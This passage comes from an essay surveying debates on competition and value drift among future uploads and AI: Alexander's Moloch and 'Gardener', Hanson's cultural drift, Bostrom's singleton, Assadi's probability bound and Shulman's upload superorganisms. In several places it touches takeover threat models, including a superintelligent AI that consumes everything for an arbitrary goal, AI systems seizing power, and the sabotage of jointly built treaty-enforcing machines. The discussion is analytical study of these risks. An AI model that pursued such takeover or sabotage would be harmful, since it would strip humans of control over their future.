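Alexander thinks only coordination could hold competition back permanently. Coordination needs an agreement and a way to enforce it, which a government, a guild, a religion or a group of students who shun cheats can all provide. Technology helps people organise, but it also lets them trade in ways no authority can trace or stop. Coordinating institutions face competition themselves. An official who cuts subsidies to campaign donors may lose to one who keeps them, and a country that restrains competition at home still faces countries that do not. That country can fall behind, join in, or spend more and more on protecting itself. Alexander concludes that coordination has to cover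 everything, and he hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to suppress all competition.

### A sect with eight children per couple

Alexander tests the argument on a case that involves no new technology, the Quiverfull movement of Christians who believe God wants them to have as many children as possible. According to a calculation in one of the movement's articles, its members would be a majority within three generations if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two.

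The arithmetic is correct. With two children per couple, the other 98% replace themselves. With eight, the sect quadruples each generation, so after three generations it has grown from 2 to 128 people for every 98 outsiders, or 57% of the total. But this assumes that every child stays. The same article reports that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults, although the movement hopes to do better. If 80% leave, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children remain, which is too few to replace the parents.

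| Generation | Sect's share if all children stay | If half stay | If 20% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 8% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 57% | 11% | 0.9% |

The table assumes that children who leave have two children per couple, like everyone else. The sect's growth rate depends on the number of children per couple multiplied by the fraction who keep its values. At eight children per couple, it needs to keep a quarter of them to maintain its numbers. The Hutterites, with nine, could lose three-quarters of every generation and still grow slowly.

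That fraction may also change. If whatever makes children likely to leave runs in families, through genes or upbringing, the members who remain will be harder to persuade to leave. This is one reason high losses in a young movement offer little comfort. Hanson suggests in *Staying Like Foragers*, another post on Overcoming Bias, that descendants of today's Amish and Haredim (strictly observant Jews) may build the civilisations that replace ours.

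For uploads, the fraction would start near 100%. Experience might change a copy later, but an owner could keep making new ones from the original file. A sect that could copy its adult members would not need to raise children or worry about what they heard at school. Alexander makes this comparison when he says we would be in serious trouble if such sects could "copy-paste themselves".

Outsiders currently persuade most of the sect's children to abandon its beliefs, but Alexander is uneasy about this persuasion too. Ideas spread because people want to repeat them. People often want to repeat what is true or useful, but they also repeat chain letters and urban legends, so the ideas that win in future may be ones that nobody would endorse on reflection.

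### Two endings

Alexander expects unrestrained competition to end in one of two ways. People might build a superintelligent AI that uses up everything else in pursuit of some arbitrary goal. Or emulated humans might copy and edit themselves until the ones who still wanted art, love or science had lost to those who didn't. He adds Bostrom's warning that consciousness could eventually be lost too.

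Alexander therefore accepts the conclusion of the parity argument. The uploads in his second ending begin as people with human values, but this does not save them. He considers their world no better than the AI's. In both, he says, everything humanity has worked for passes to a process in which it serves no purpose.

The two endings come about differently. A single AI that has defeated every rival is not in a multipolar trap, because it has nobody left to compete with. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's argument in terms that apply to both. Almost everything people value uses resources, so a process that optimises for one thing and gives no weight to another will take resources away from the other, and will take more as it grows more powerful. This holds whether the process is one machine with a fixed goal or a million firms with no common goal.

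Alexander thinks competition is in one respect worse than a single superintelligence. Some people would welcome a superintelligence that replaced us, as a higher form of life. Alexander discusses Bostrom's response to them, that such a being could have nearly the whole universe and still leave a small part of it for humans. A single AI could at least agree to this, but under competition there is nobody to make the agreement, and whoever gave up a galaxy for humans to live in would lose ground to someone who kept it.

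### How intense competition really is

Mowshowitz's main objection is that the world does not look the way Alexander's argument implies. Economists call competition perfect when a market has many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information and no barriers to entry. The price in such a market falls to the cost of making one more unit, so sellers have nothing to spend on kindness. In his next post, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy all value, but writes "Yet value remains" and concludes that real competition is imperfect.

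He goes through Alexander's examples. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, most communities get people to do their share, and coffee is not full of poison. Scientists noticed that many of their results were unreliable and began to improve their methods. He also suspects that people who sacrifice everything to their work usually do so to impress others who have done the same, and gain little efficiency from it. He admits he has not yet justified this suspicion.

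Alexander could accept almost all of this, since he brings in the four restraints to explain why life is better than his examples suggest. He would find it harder to explain why people had plenty that was worth having even before they escaped the Malthusian condition, a fact Mowshowitz mentions only briefly. Peasants near subsistence sang, told stories and fell in love, so spare resources cannot be the whole explanation. Alexander would have to say that physical limits protected much of this, because a peasant could not remove his wish to sing and nobody could replace him with a copy that lacked it.

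The two then disagree mostly about the present. Mowshowitz says that refusing to give in "won't cut it" against a superhuman AI or any other very strong optimising process, but he objects to people who talk as if one had already arrived. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a post that builds on his reply, also takes from it the point that competition never settles into a fixed state, because conditions keep changing and nobody knows the best strategy. This would help only until technology stopped advancing. Assadi warns that the winning practices could then stay dominant indefinitely.

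Alexander has since argued that total competition can even prevent changes that would make competitors more successful. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he imagines eyeless animals that need three separate mutations to develop an eye. Each mutation raises an animal's food needs by 1%, and none helps without the other two. Under intense competition, animals with one mutation always lose to animals with none, so eyes never evolve. Under weaker competition, a few of these animals survive long enough for their descendants to acquire the other mutations, and animals that can see then displace the rest. He calls this freedom from competitive pressure "slack", a term he credits to Mowshowitz.

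No animal can choose on its own to compete less, but a group with shared rules can sometimes make its members do so. A university that gives its researchers tenure may produce better work than one that reviews them every year, and other universities may copy it. Alexander compares this to the body, whose immune system destroys cells that harm the others by multiplying. Competition between groups helps much less when their members share no rules. In one experiment, scientists killed off groups of insects that grew too large and rewarded groups that stayed small. They hoped the insects would evolve to have fewer young, but the insects evolved to eat one another's young instead.

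These examples give Alexander's critics a reason to expect some leisure to survive even in a very competitive world. But tenure benefits the university only because it leads to better research. Competition between groups would protect free time only if it eventually helped the group compete, so a hobby that never did would still disappear.

### Whether people would act together

Artir objects on Nintil that Alexander's traps seem to need people who are completely selfish, and says that making people 95% selfish would be enough to escape many of them. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or complains. Everybody hates the rule, but nobody dares to break it. Artir replies that sooner or later someone would criticise it over dinner, and their family would not kill them. The family would talk to friends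 they trust, and the rule would collapse once enough people knew that others hated it too.

People can also change their own incentives. Artir suggests that the fish farmers sign a contract that takes effect only if all thousand of them sign, with a fine for anyone who later switches off a filter. Each owner then chooses between earning $700 a month and earning nothing. One of them might refuse to sign unless the others paid him, and Artir admits that a court would have to settle who had the right to pollute the lake. He also cites research that found no race to the bottom in pollution standards, though he accepts some evidence of one in labour regulation.

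The contract works because a court can enforce it, so it is an example of coordination, one of the restraints on competition that Alexander himself names. Artir replies that institutions much smaller than a state can enforce rules, and he cites studies of order among pirates and prison gangs. This seems right for people who meet repeatedly and live at about the same speed. It is less clear who could enforce rules between powers that are light years apart, or against an upload that had made a million copies of itself before a court could hear the case.

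Alexander has a further answer to the point about selfishness. On the island, art dies out even if the average rat is attached to it, because rats vary and the least attached leave the most descendants. Similarly, if people are 95% selfish on average, some will be 100% selfish, and they could take over wherever generosity was a disadvantage, like the few uploads willing to make copies that work for bare subsistence. But Artir's examples of cooperation suggest that generosity often isn't a disadvantage. He says that uploads could be made to respect rights, as people are now, but he counts uploads and superintelligence among the problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. He thinks we are fairly safe until they arrive.

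### Whether winning takes more than one thing

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when Alexander's essay appeared, doubts that strong competition has to destroy everything except its target. Suppose candidates can win elections through good looks or good policies. They will choose whichever is easier, probably good looks, and give up the other. But if different voters insist on different things, a candidate may need at least some of both, and then even ruthless competition will preserve a minimum of good policy. Armstrong thinks nobody has shown which kind of competition is more common.

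Alexander also thinks technology could help. Better science would make it easier to discover that a plantation used a toxic pesticide, and the plantation would then risk losing its customers, because "our food is harming us" is an easy story to publicise. Some commenters on his post were less confident. One pointed out that the American food industry had successfully lobbied for laws against filming how farms treat their animals.

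Alexander's coffee plantation suggests an answer to Armstrong's main point. Besides producing good coffee, the plantation has to offer tolerable jobs, but only until robots can replace its workers. Many of the minimums that protect people today exist because someone needs their work, money or votes, and technology can remove that need. Armstrong's argument is less vulnerable to this objection when the requirement does not depend on humans. For example, if good planning needs curiosity, competition will preserve curiosity in whoever does the planning.

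Armstrong also suggests that a little coordination could turn Bostrom's society of mindless modules, which has nobody to benefit from it, into something good. Suppose engineers could take useful parts of uploaded minds, without harming anyone, and connect them into workers that were clearly not conscious. If humans and conscious uploads owned these workers, the economy would resemble today's, with machines doing the work and people enjoying the results. But owners compete too, so those who spent their income on enjoyment would, like Bostrom's hobbyists, depend on property rights to survive.

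## Hanson's opposite diagnosis: human culture drifts because selection is too weak

Robin Hanson agrees with Bostrom and Alexander that competition among uploads would change human values quickly, and he described the process before they did. But he does not think the result would be a catastrophe. Since 2024 he has argued that weak selection is the nearer danger, because cultures change fast and almost nothing removes the harmful changes.

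### Why poor uploads might still have good lives

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having company, so she asks only whether the copy would find life worth living, and she agrees if it could earn enough for a minimum standard of living. She accepts further offers until wages for contract lawyers fall to that minimum. A few such uploads are enough to set the wage, and a large share of contract lawyers could end up being copies of one person.

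The uploads who multiply are those who value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed up the change by lending to capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Hanson expects selection to remove "frills" that add nothing to long-term productivity. He also expects it to weaken the fear of death, until losing a copy seems little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. The wish for children would be harder to change, but children would be a poor investment in a world where trained adults can be copied.

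This is close to Bostrom's drudgery scenario, but Hanson judges it differently. He argues that poor copies would exist because their originals preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents today accept the expense of children. Total wealth would rise, so ordinary humans who owned a share of the new economy could stop working and still grow richer. Selection would not make uploads as poor as possible, since those who copied themselves recklessly would lose out to those who invested in skills. Hanson kept his generally favourable view of such lives in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on an upload society.

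His case depends heavily on the uploads' own judgement that their lives are worth living. That judgement is weak evidence, because selection would favour minds that reach it under almost any conditions. It also matters less if uploads cannot refuse. Hanson warns that thieves who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves.

### How a culture loses its steering

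Hanson's concern about the present came later. In his index, *My Culture Posts*, he lists about fifty posts on culture from January 2024 to February 2025 and directs readers first to *Beware Cultural Drift* (April 2024). *Our Big Oops* (2025) states the argument briefly.

Hanson's diagnosis starts from the idea that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to copying one another. Copying spreads bad habits as well as good ones, so something has to filter out the bad ones. This filter works well for anything that one person or firm can change alone. If a factory profits from a new machine, its rivals buy the same machine. Hanson thinks innovation in technology and business is faster than ever.

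Shared norms are harder to test. Suppose nearly everyone in a country studies until thirty before starting a family. A couple who have three children by twenty-five may lose friends, status and job prospects, and their experience is little evidence of how the country would fare if everyone did the same. Only a whole culture can try out such a norm, so selection can improve shared norms only if there are many cultures with different norms and those with harmful ones shrink or disappear.

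Hanson compares this to driving. A car stays on the road if the driver's corrections keep up with bends and skids. He thinks the corrections to culture have become weaker and the bends sharper.

| | Three centuries ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | One dominant culture that elites share worldwide |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often struck, and neighbours replaced cultures that failed | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility take centuries to matter |
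| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
| Change from within | Peasants were reluctant to change their customs | People admire activists who change customs |

Norms can then go wrong at random or slip in a predictable direction. Hanson suspects that farming societies survived by suppressing inclinations inherited from foragers, and that these inclinations return when the pressure eases. He expects more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity as a result, and less war, work, religion and childbearing.

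Hanson's concept of cultural drift is therefore broader than random drift. It can include changes that people would endorse on reflection. For example, a campaign against a cruel custom counts as drift in his sense if it succeeds for reasons unrelated to survival.

### Who would inherit the world

Hanson suspects that drift contributes to mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on medicine and education, but he thinks its role in falling fertility is the most plausible. In *The Luxury of Children* (2026), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde writes that world fertility fell below the replacement rate in 2025. This rate is the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant over the long run. He expects world population to peak around 2055. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) quotes a similar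 judgement, that humanity is "likely" below replacement and that neither wars nor pandemics had ever caused this.

Hanson forecasts that if such trends continue, population and the economy will shrink and innovation will nearly stop. Small, insular and fertile religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim would then dominate within a few centuries. He says these groups have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of two million would reach eight billion, roughly today's world population, after twelve doublings, or 240 years. He compares them to the early Christians, who took over the Roman Empire after growing at a similar pace for three centuries.

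The forecast is sensitive to its assumptions. If the doubling time lengthened to forty years, the same growth would take 480 years. A commenter under *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post about a 2024 talk by Hanson, suggests that growing Amish and Mennonite communities might rediscover liberal values, and that the liberal branches could become the majority.

Hanson's claim that fewer people would mean little innovation is also disputed. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a sympathetic interviewer of Hanson's, traces the claim to economic models, including one by Charles Jones, who says his results "are not a forecast". The essay also quotes Robert Boyd, a leading scholar of cultural evolution, who thinks modern science depends less on population size than village innovation did. Boyd says he would worry more about a world of 100,000 people than about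 a decline from ten billion. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But Hanson accepts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, and recent progress in AI makes the predicted loss of innovation the most doubtful part of his forecast.

Even if he is right, the decline might not be permanent. In the 2024 talk he called it "pretty bad" but "not existential", because humanity would survive and civilisation would eventually recover. He also expects the new majority to grow rich, form its own world culture and start drifting in turn. In October 2026, Hanson warned that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find new ways to drive adaptation. Such a cycle could meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk if it kept humanity from ever achieving most of its potential.

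### Whether low fertility shows that values have gone wrong

A population whose fertility stays below replacement will shrink, so low fertility is maladaptive in the sense that it leaves fewer descendants. It is less clear that drifting values caused the low fertility.

Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, give Hanson some support. They review the evidence and conclude that parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms about work, parenting, gender and leisure have changed. They think these "shifting priorities" explain more of today's low fertility than the costs or policies of any particular period. But they also note that people now have more alternatives to raising children. If those alternatives improved, people might have fewer children even if their values had not changed.

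Fernández-Villaverde puts more weight on costs. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026), an article on his research with Patrick Norrick, he argues that modern life has made childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. He also finds that many rich countries now have higher fertility than many poor ones. Hanson could answer that poor countries have copied the norms of a rich elite, but they could equally have adopted its schools, cities and jobs. High fertility among the Amish and Haredim doesn't show which explanation is right either, because insular groups keep their members away from many of modern life's alternatives as well as its norms.

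*Understanding and predicting cultural change* (2026) describes a research programme that goes further by treating lower fertility as an adaptive response to changed conditions. A small family may well suit parents in a society where each child needs twenty years of education. Hanson could still be right, because a choice can suit the people who make it and still cause their culture to shrink.

Hanson himself gave a simpler explanation in 1994. He reported the Darwinian view that Europe's shrinking populations were a "temporary aberration" that arose because human surroundings had changed faster than human values could evolve. Bostrom's account of desires that predate contraception is similar. Neither explanation depends on activists or a world culture. The fertility figures support Hanson's claim that selection is not correcting a harmful mismatch, but they do not show that changes in values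 produced it.

### Strong selection and weak selection

Bostrom and Alexander fear selection so strong that it removes everything that gives no competitive advantage, whereas Hanson fears that norms will change faster than selection can correct them. Alexander thinks wealth protects art and leisure because it lets people afford things that do not help them survive, but Hanson thinks the same wealth protects harmful norms.

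Alexander and Hanson are partly talking about different traits. Most of Alexander's examples concern firms, politicians and others who can be replaced quickly. Hanson agrees that competition between firms is strong, and credits it with innovation. His complaint is about customs that nobody can change alone. A country could have both problems, with companies that sacrifice everything to profit and family norms that competition never tests.

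Selection could also become strong again if fast-growing groups or uploads bring back the Malthusian condition. The kind of competition Bostrom describes might then follow the decline Hanson warns of.

Hanson's fear is compatible with his 2025 review, which treated the parity argument's conclusion about descendants as absurd. In the review he denies that changed values must be worthless and murderous, while in the essays on drift he argues that they may fail to keep a civilisation going. He and his opponents therefore agree that unchecked change in human values is a grave danger, but Bostrom would respond by restraining competition, and Hanson would mostly like to restore it.

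### Remedies, including competition among machines

Restoring selection would be painful. War, famine and disease used to supply it, and Hanson does not want to bring them back. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists his other options. The world could split into dozens of insular cultures that still trade but travel and talk much less with one another. Economic growth could slow until the economy took two hundred years to double. People could come to see cultural activists as villains, or return wholesale to the norms of successful cultures from before 1700. In *Nature, Culture, Or Law?* (2024) he adds full capitalism, an autocrat who promises to fix the problem, and futarchy, a form of government that uses betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal. The goal would include some long-term achievement that drift would prevent.

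Hanson's interviewer sees obstacles to nearly every solution to cultural drift. Children in small experimental communities tend to join the wider culture unless the community is very insular, and most people dislike insular communities and call them cults. Governments that tried to engineer culture have mostly failed, sometimes terribly. People also resist applying the profit motive to marriage or child-rearing.

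Paying parents would be less drastic. Yair Halberstadt's *Revisiting Hansonian Fertility Policy* (2026) discusses a scheme that gives parents a share of the taxes their children later pay. In Hanson's extension, parents can sell that share at once. Halberstadt expects many parents to refuse, because having children for personal gain is taboo. He would have the government sell the share to a company and give parents the money as a baby bonus. Both versions might raise fertility, but they wouldn't restore selection among norms in general.

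Hanson is more hopeful about machines. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he writes that human-level AI or uploads could solve cultural drift if they arrive before civilisation declines. Most people oppose letting capitalism control much more of human life, but they seem willing to let it control AIs. Competition for profit could then shape AI cultures strongly enough to end drift. He thinks this could fail if people love AIs too much and shield them from the market, as they shield humans. It could also fail if people fear AIs too much and pass laws that tie them to human culture, which is roughly what many safety researchers hope to do.

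So Hanson's most hopeful remedy is close to the future that Bostrom and Alexander want to prevent. A commenter under the post asks why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. Another objection in the comments is that Hanson treats several meanings of "adaptive" as one. An AI that earns money for its owner gets copied, but habits that earn money don't necessarily help people raise families, and birth rates have fallen in modern capitalist societies. Competition among AIs might therefore keep the economy growing while human cultures continue to shrink.

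### Whether adaptive values are good values

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if the Amish replace today's liberal culture, a fertile culture has displaced an infertile one, which is how selection is supposed to work. The harms Hanson mentions, such as lost liberality and centuries with little innovation, are harms by the standards of the dying culture. Hanson largely accepts this in a reply under the post. He says people who value things about their culture should want it to survive, just as Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to prevent its fall. He adds that the fall of a worldwide culture would probably be destructive for everyone.

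Hanson replies to people who don't care whether their values are adaptive that "maladaptive lineages go away", and a lineage that is gone can achieve nothing. This shows that survival is necessary for long-term aims, but not that it is enough, because a lineage can survive by giving up the aim. If the descendants of music lovers prospered because they stopped caring about music, they would do nothing for music.

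Hanson might reply that this depends on how broadly one describes the aim. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson points out that someone may accept the loss of a song if its genre survives, the loss of the genre if music survives, or even the loss of music if people still enjoy something similarly complex and skilful. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. But the lack of an exact stopping point doesn't make every loss acceptable, and most people would not accept a world without any conscious experience.

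Hanson holds truth-seeking sacred, but he told his interviewer that it would probably not survive the decline and the return of Malthusian pressure. The interviewer thinks it is useful enough to last, and suggests that something like monasteries could preserve it through a dark age. Stronger selection would protect truth-seeking only where knowing the truth helped a group compete, and Hanson has often argued that people benefit from deceiving themselves.

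## Proposals to halt the competition through a singleton or its alternatives

In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom argues that people would have to change what competition among uploads rewards to keep it from gradually removing consciousness and leisure, and that only a singleton could sustain that change. He thinks trying to stop harmful kinds of mind from appearing would fail.

### Why a local remedy would fail

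A government that banned uploads from handing their personal decisions to rented modules would have to check every copy and modification for as long as uploads existed. A single variant that escaped inspection could multiply until its descendants were the majority. Bostrom therefore wants to change the conditions of reproductive success so that being harmful gives a variant no advantage. For example, a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds.

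This remedy redirects selection without ending it. In the invented example, eudaemonic uploads grow at 90% of their rivals' rate because they spend a tenth of their surplus on leisure. Taxing away a tenth of the rivals' surplus would equalize the growth rates, so each group's share would stay constant. Anyone could still work every waking hour, but the extra work would no longer fund more copies.

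The tax would create another gap, however, between places that levy it and places that don't. Suppose half the world's uploads pay it, and the other half are hard workers whose government refuses to impose it. After the untaxed half has doubled 33 times, which would take about a month at one doubling a day, the taxed half makes up only about 9% of the total. The government that levies the tax would have the problem Alexander describes, in which a country that restrains competition at home falls behind those that don't. Bostrom concludes that only a power without rivals could sustain such a policy.

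In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman reaches the same conclusion about national regulation. He considers an economy of uploads that doubles every few weeks. If one country allowed a more productive kind of upload that others prohibited, it could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their rules to prevent this, or the less regulated country might spread its values by force.

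The argument depends heavily on how quickly competitors fall behind. A country that gives its workers long holidays may grow slightly more slowly than its neighbours for decades without losing its independence, and it has time to change course if the gap becomes serious. It would not have that time if it fell behind by the same proportion every day rather than every year.

Without a singleton, markets might not keep good lives going. Rich eudaemonic minds could perhaps pay for such lives, as music lovers pay musicians, but a future full of conscious minds would please everyone who wants one, whoever paid for it, so each person has a reason to leave the expense to others. Those who did pay would have less to spend on growth, and their share of total spending would shrink. Markets also respond only to what buyers want. If most buyers were modules without experiences, they would have no reason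 to pay for anyone else to have them.

### What could count as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as having the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government that ruled all of Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

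Many arrangements fit this definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an upload who became superintelligent and took over the world. He also includes cases that few people would call government. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, they would together form a singleton. A moral code could also form one if it required its followers to favour other followers. As the code spread, outsiders would have fewer and fewer potential partners, until even people who didn't care about its content would benefit from joining. This would work only if followers could tell who was complying.

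Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democracy, in which people with very different goals live under common rules, so it need not manage everyone's lives. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions so quietly that people hardly noticed it. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human organisation has already grown from bands to nation states and international institutions. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to create, while widespread encryption could make a centrally controlled one harder to create.

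Alexander's Gardener is a superintelligence that fills this role. In another essay from his series on AI and control, Joe Carlsmith traces how Alexander arrives at the idea. Alexander first describes a trade-off that he calls a really hard problem. Central coordination risks producing a Stalin, while freedom from all authority leaves people stuck in every multipolar trap. By the end of his essay, he sides with central coordination and describes a Gardener over the entire universe as "the only way" to keep competition from eroding human values.

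Alexander thinks that competition for office corrupts institutions. A machine with stable goals would appeal to someone with this view because it would not have to win elections. But his plan requires someone to build a superintelligence that reliably cares about human values and to decide whose values it should follow. People who fear AI regard the first of these as an unsolved problem.

### Three conditions that could prevent an unchosen future

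Guive Assadi starts from Bostrom's point that a singleton could solve global coordination problems, but he also looks for other solutions. He names three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he says he is not advocating world government.

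A **world government** could prevent competition by banning practices that are profitable or militarily useful but that almost nobody wants to spread. In the interview, Assadi gives the example of space settlement, where a world government could assign property rights and take territory back from settlers who broke the rules, so that the people most willing to sacrifice everything for speed would not own it all. He says he doesn't know how anyone would police such distances.

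Such a government could form by agreement or by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. The United States and China each produce roughly 15% today, and a similar acceleration might take one of them to 95%. But several countries might accelerate together, and wealth doesn't translate directly into power. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make it very dangerous to attack.

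A world government would also have to last, because competition could resume as soon as it broke up. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time before Earth stops supporting life. Competition could also resume if an expanding civilisation met another one. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with raising this problem but leaves it aside.

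**Strong multilateral coordination** means that separate powers agree to rules and enforce them without a common ruler. Assadi takes an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered locations, spaced far enough apart not to interfere with one another. Each fisher drew a location by lot and moved to the next one every day. Anyone who cheated would usually be fishing in someone else's location, and that person had good reason to object. Countries have sometimes done something similar, as when they agreed to restrict chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

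Agreements are harder when the parties cannot trust each other to keep them. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting. But the weaker country has no guarantee that the stronger one won't use its gains to demand more. Assadi discusses treaties that would require each country to deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it broke the rules. He also mentions "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreement.

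Rivals might sabotage such a machine while helping to build it. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to hide a flaw in innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could take credit for dismantling fakes and keep its weapons. Coordination against value drift can also fail because it depends on the parties still wanting what the agreement protects. If competition has already changed what they want, they may see no reason to sign.

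**A strong defensive advantage** would make agreement unnecessary. If powers cannot conquer one another, each can keep its inefficient customs whatever the others do. Assadi suggests that foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers long had no ships that could reach them. The expansion of the universe will similarly separate groups of galaxies, but only after tens of billions of years. Defence might become dominant sooner, though Assadi considers this uncertain. Anyone hoping to benefit would have to survive the competition until then, and might have to consume less now for the sake of a very distant future.

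### A lower bound on the chance of failure

Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He does not put numbers into it. The following ones are invented to show how it works.

| No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
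|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 24% |
| 21% | 21% | 21% | 0.9% |

The second row shows why the later probabilities must account for the earlier failures. The distrust that prevents a world government may also prevent treaties, so someone who knows that world government has failed should often be more pessimistic about treaties.

The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. In the interview, Assadi says he does not see how one could be avoided in that case. If competition might stay weak for other reasons, the result should be lower. For example, if the chance of an evolutionary future were 80% when all three conditions were absent, the bound in the first row would fall to about 14%. Assadi adjusts separately for the chance that humanity dies out or AI systems seize power first.

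The result is a minimum because even a world government might do nothing about competition or act too late. Assadi concludes that only someone with a particular set of very confident beliefs can dismiss an evolutionary future. The last row suggests that a low minimum takes less confidence than this implies. A person who is 79% sure of success at each stage gets a minimum below 1%. But they can dismiss the danger only if they also trust that whichever condition succeeds will be used to control competition.

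The formula gives the chance of an evolutionary future, whether good or bad, and not the chance of value erosion, a term Assadi credits to Allan Dafoe. Assadi connects the two by arguing that being good at competing and being morally desirable are different properties, and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly. If the best futures are many times better than merely good ones, an imperfect match could lose most of the possible value. He leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

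He is also unsure whether anyone can do much about it. He measures tractability as the probability of value erosion if nobody tries to prevent it, minus the probability if people do try. He expects this difference to be smaller than for more immediate risks, because on the views that make value erosion likely, deliberate decisions have little influence on history. If Bostrom is right that the process would be hard to stop once started, people could have a great deal of influence now and almost none afterwards, which gives some reason to disagree.

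### Whether competition could favour coordination

Shulman's 2010 paper suggests that competition among uploads could itself produce powerful coordinators. He describes superorganisms, which are groups of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, as worker ants do for their colony.

Such a group could save an upload at its most alert, make a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Its workers would never be tired, which Shulman thinks could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep those that performed best, and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, unlike self-interested uploads. They could also agree to be deleted before experience changed their values, so that the group always consisted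 of fresh copies whose loyalties it had already tested.

Shulman thinks some people already hold views that might lead them to accept such a life. He cites a 2009 survey that asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers in the main group accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. He recognises that this evidence is limited, because the survey did not ask about deleting one copy while its siblings lived on.

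Superorganisms could have military as well as economic advantages. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own members in the retaliation. Ordinary people would regard such losses as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat them like its everyday deletions and replace the lost members with the help of captured hardware.

He argues that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, which would increase the danger of one with terrible values but reduce the danger of endless competition. Rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty through inspection teams that contained copies from every side. Each team would send only short, public messages, and its members would be regularly reset to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't take military secrets home. If enough groups joined, the arrangement could grow into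 a singleton.

However, competition might produce a coordinator only after removing much of what Bostrom wanted a coordinator to protect, since workers who exist for an hour and accept deletion have little room for friendship or play. Shulman warns that uploads could develop quite inhuman values before they managed to coordinate, and suggests selecting and training the first uploads for benevolence.

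Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow so large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that evolution and business produce strong loyalty within small units, such as a single organism or a firm, but much less within a species or a nation. Copies who do different jobs also have to learn different things, so a group that kept replacing them with new copies of one original would lose much of what they had learned and would innovate less. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could supply most of the benefits more efficiently. For instance, an upload could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. He says Shulman has shown at most that upload organisations might be somewhat larger than human ones.

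Hanson's point about specialised work is a good reason to doubt that copies of one person would run the whole economy. It is a weaker objection to Shulman's treaty, which needs trustworthy inspectors but lets everyone else hold different values and do different jobs.

### Oppression and decay

Bostrom accepts that a singleton could turn out badly, and that this would be worse than the failure of one state. When a state adopts a ruinous system, its rivals can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to more successful neighbours. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. "All the eggs are in one basket", he writes. He adds that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton prevent internal challenges forever.

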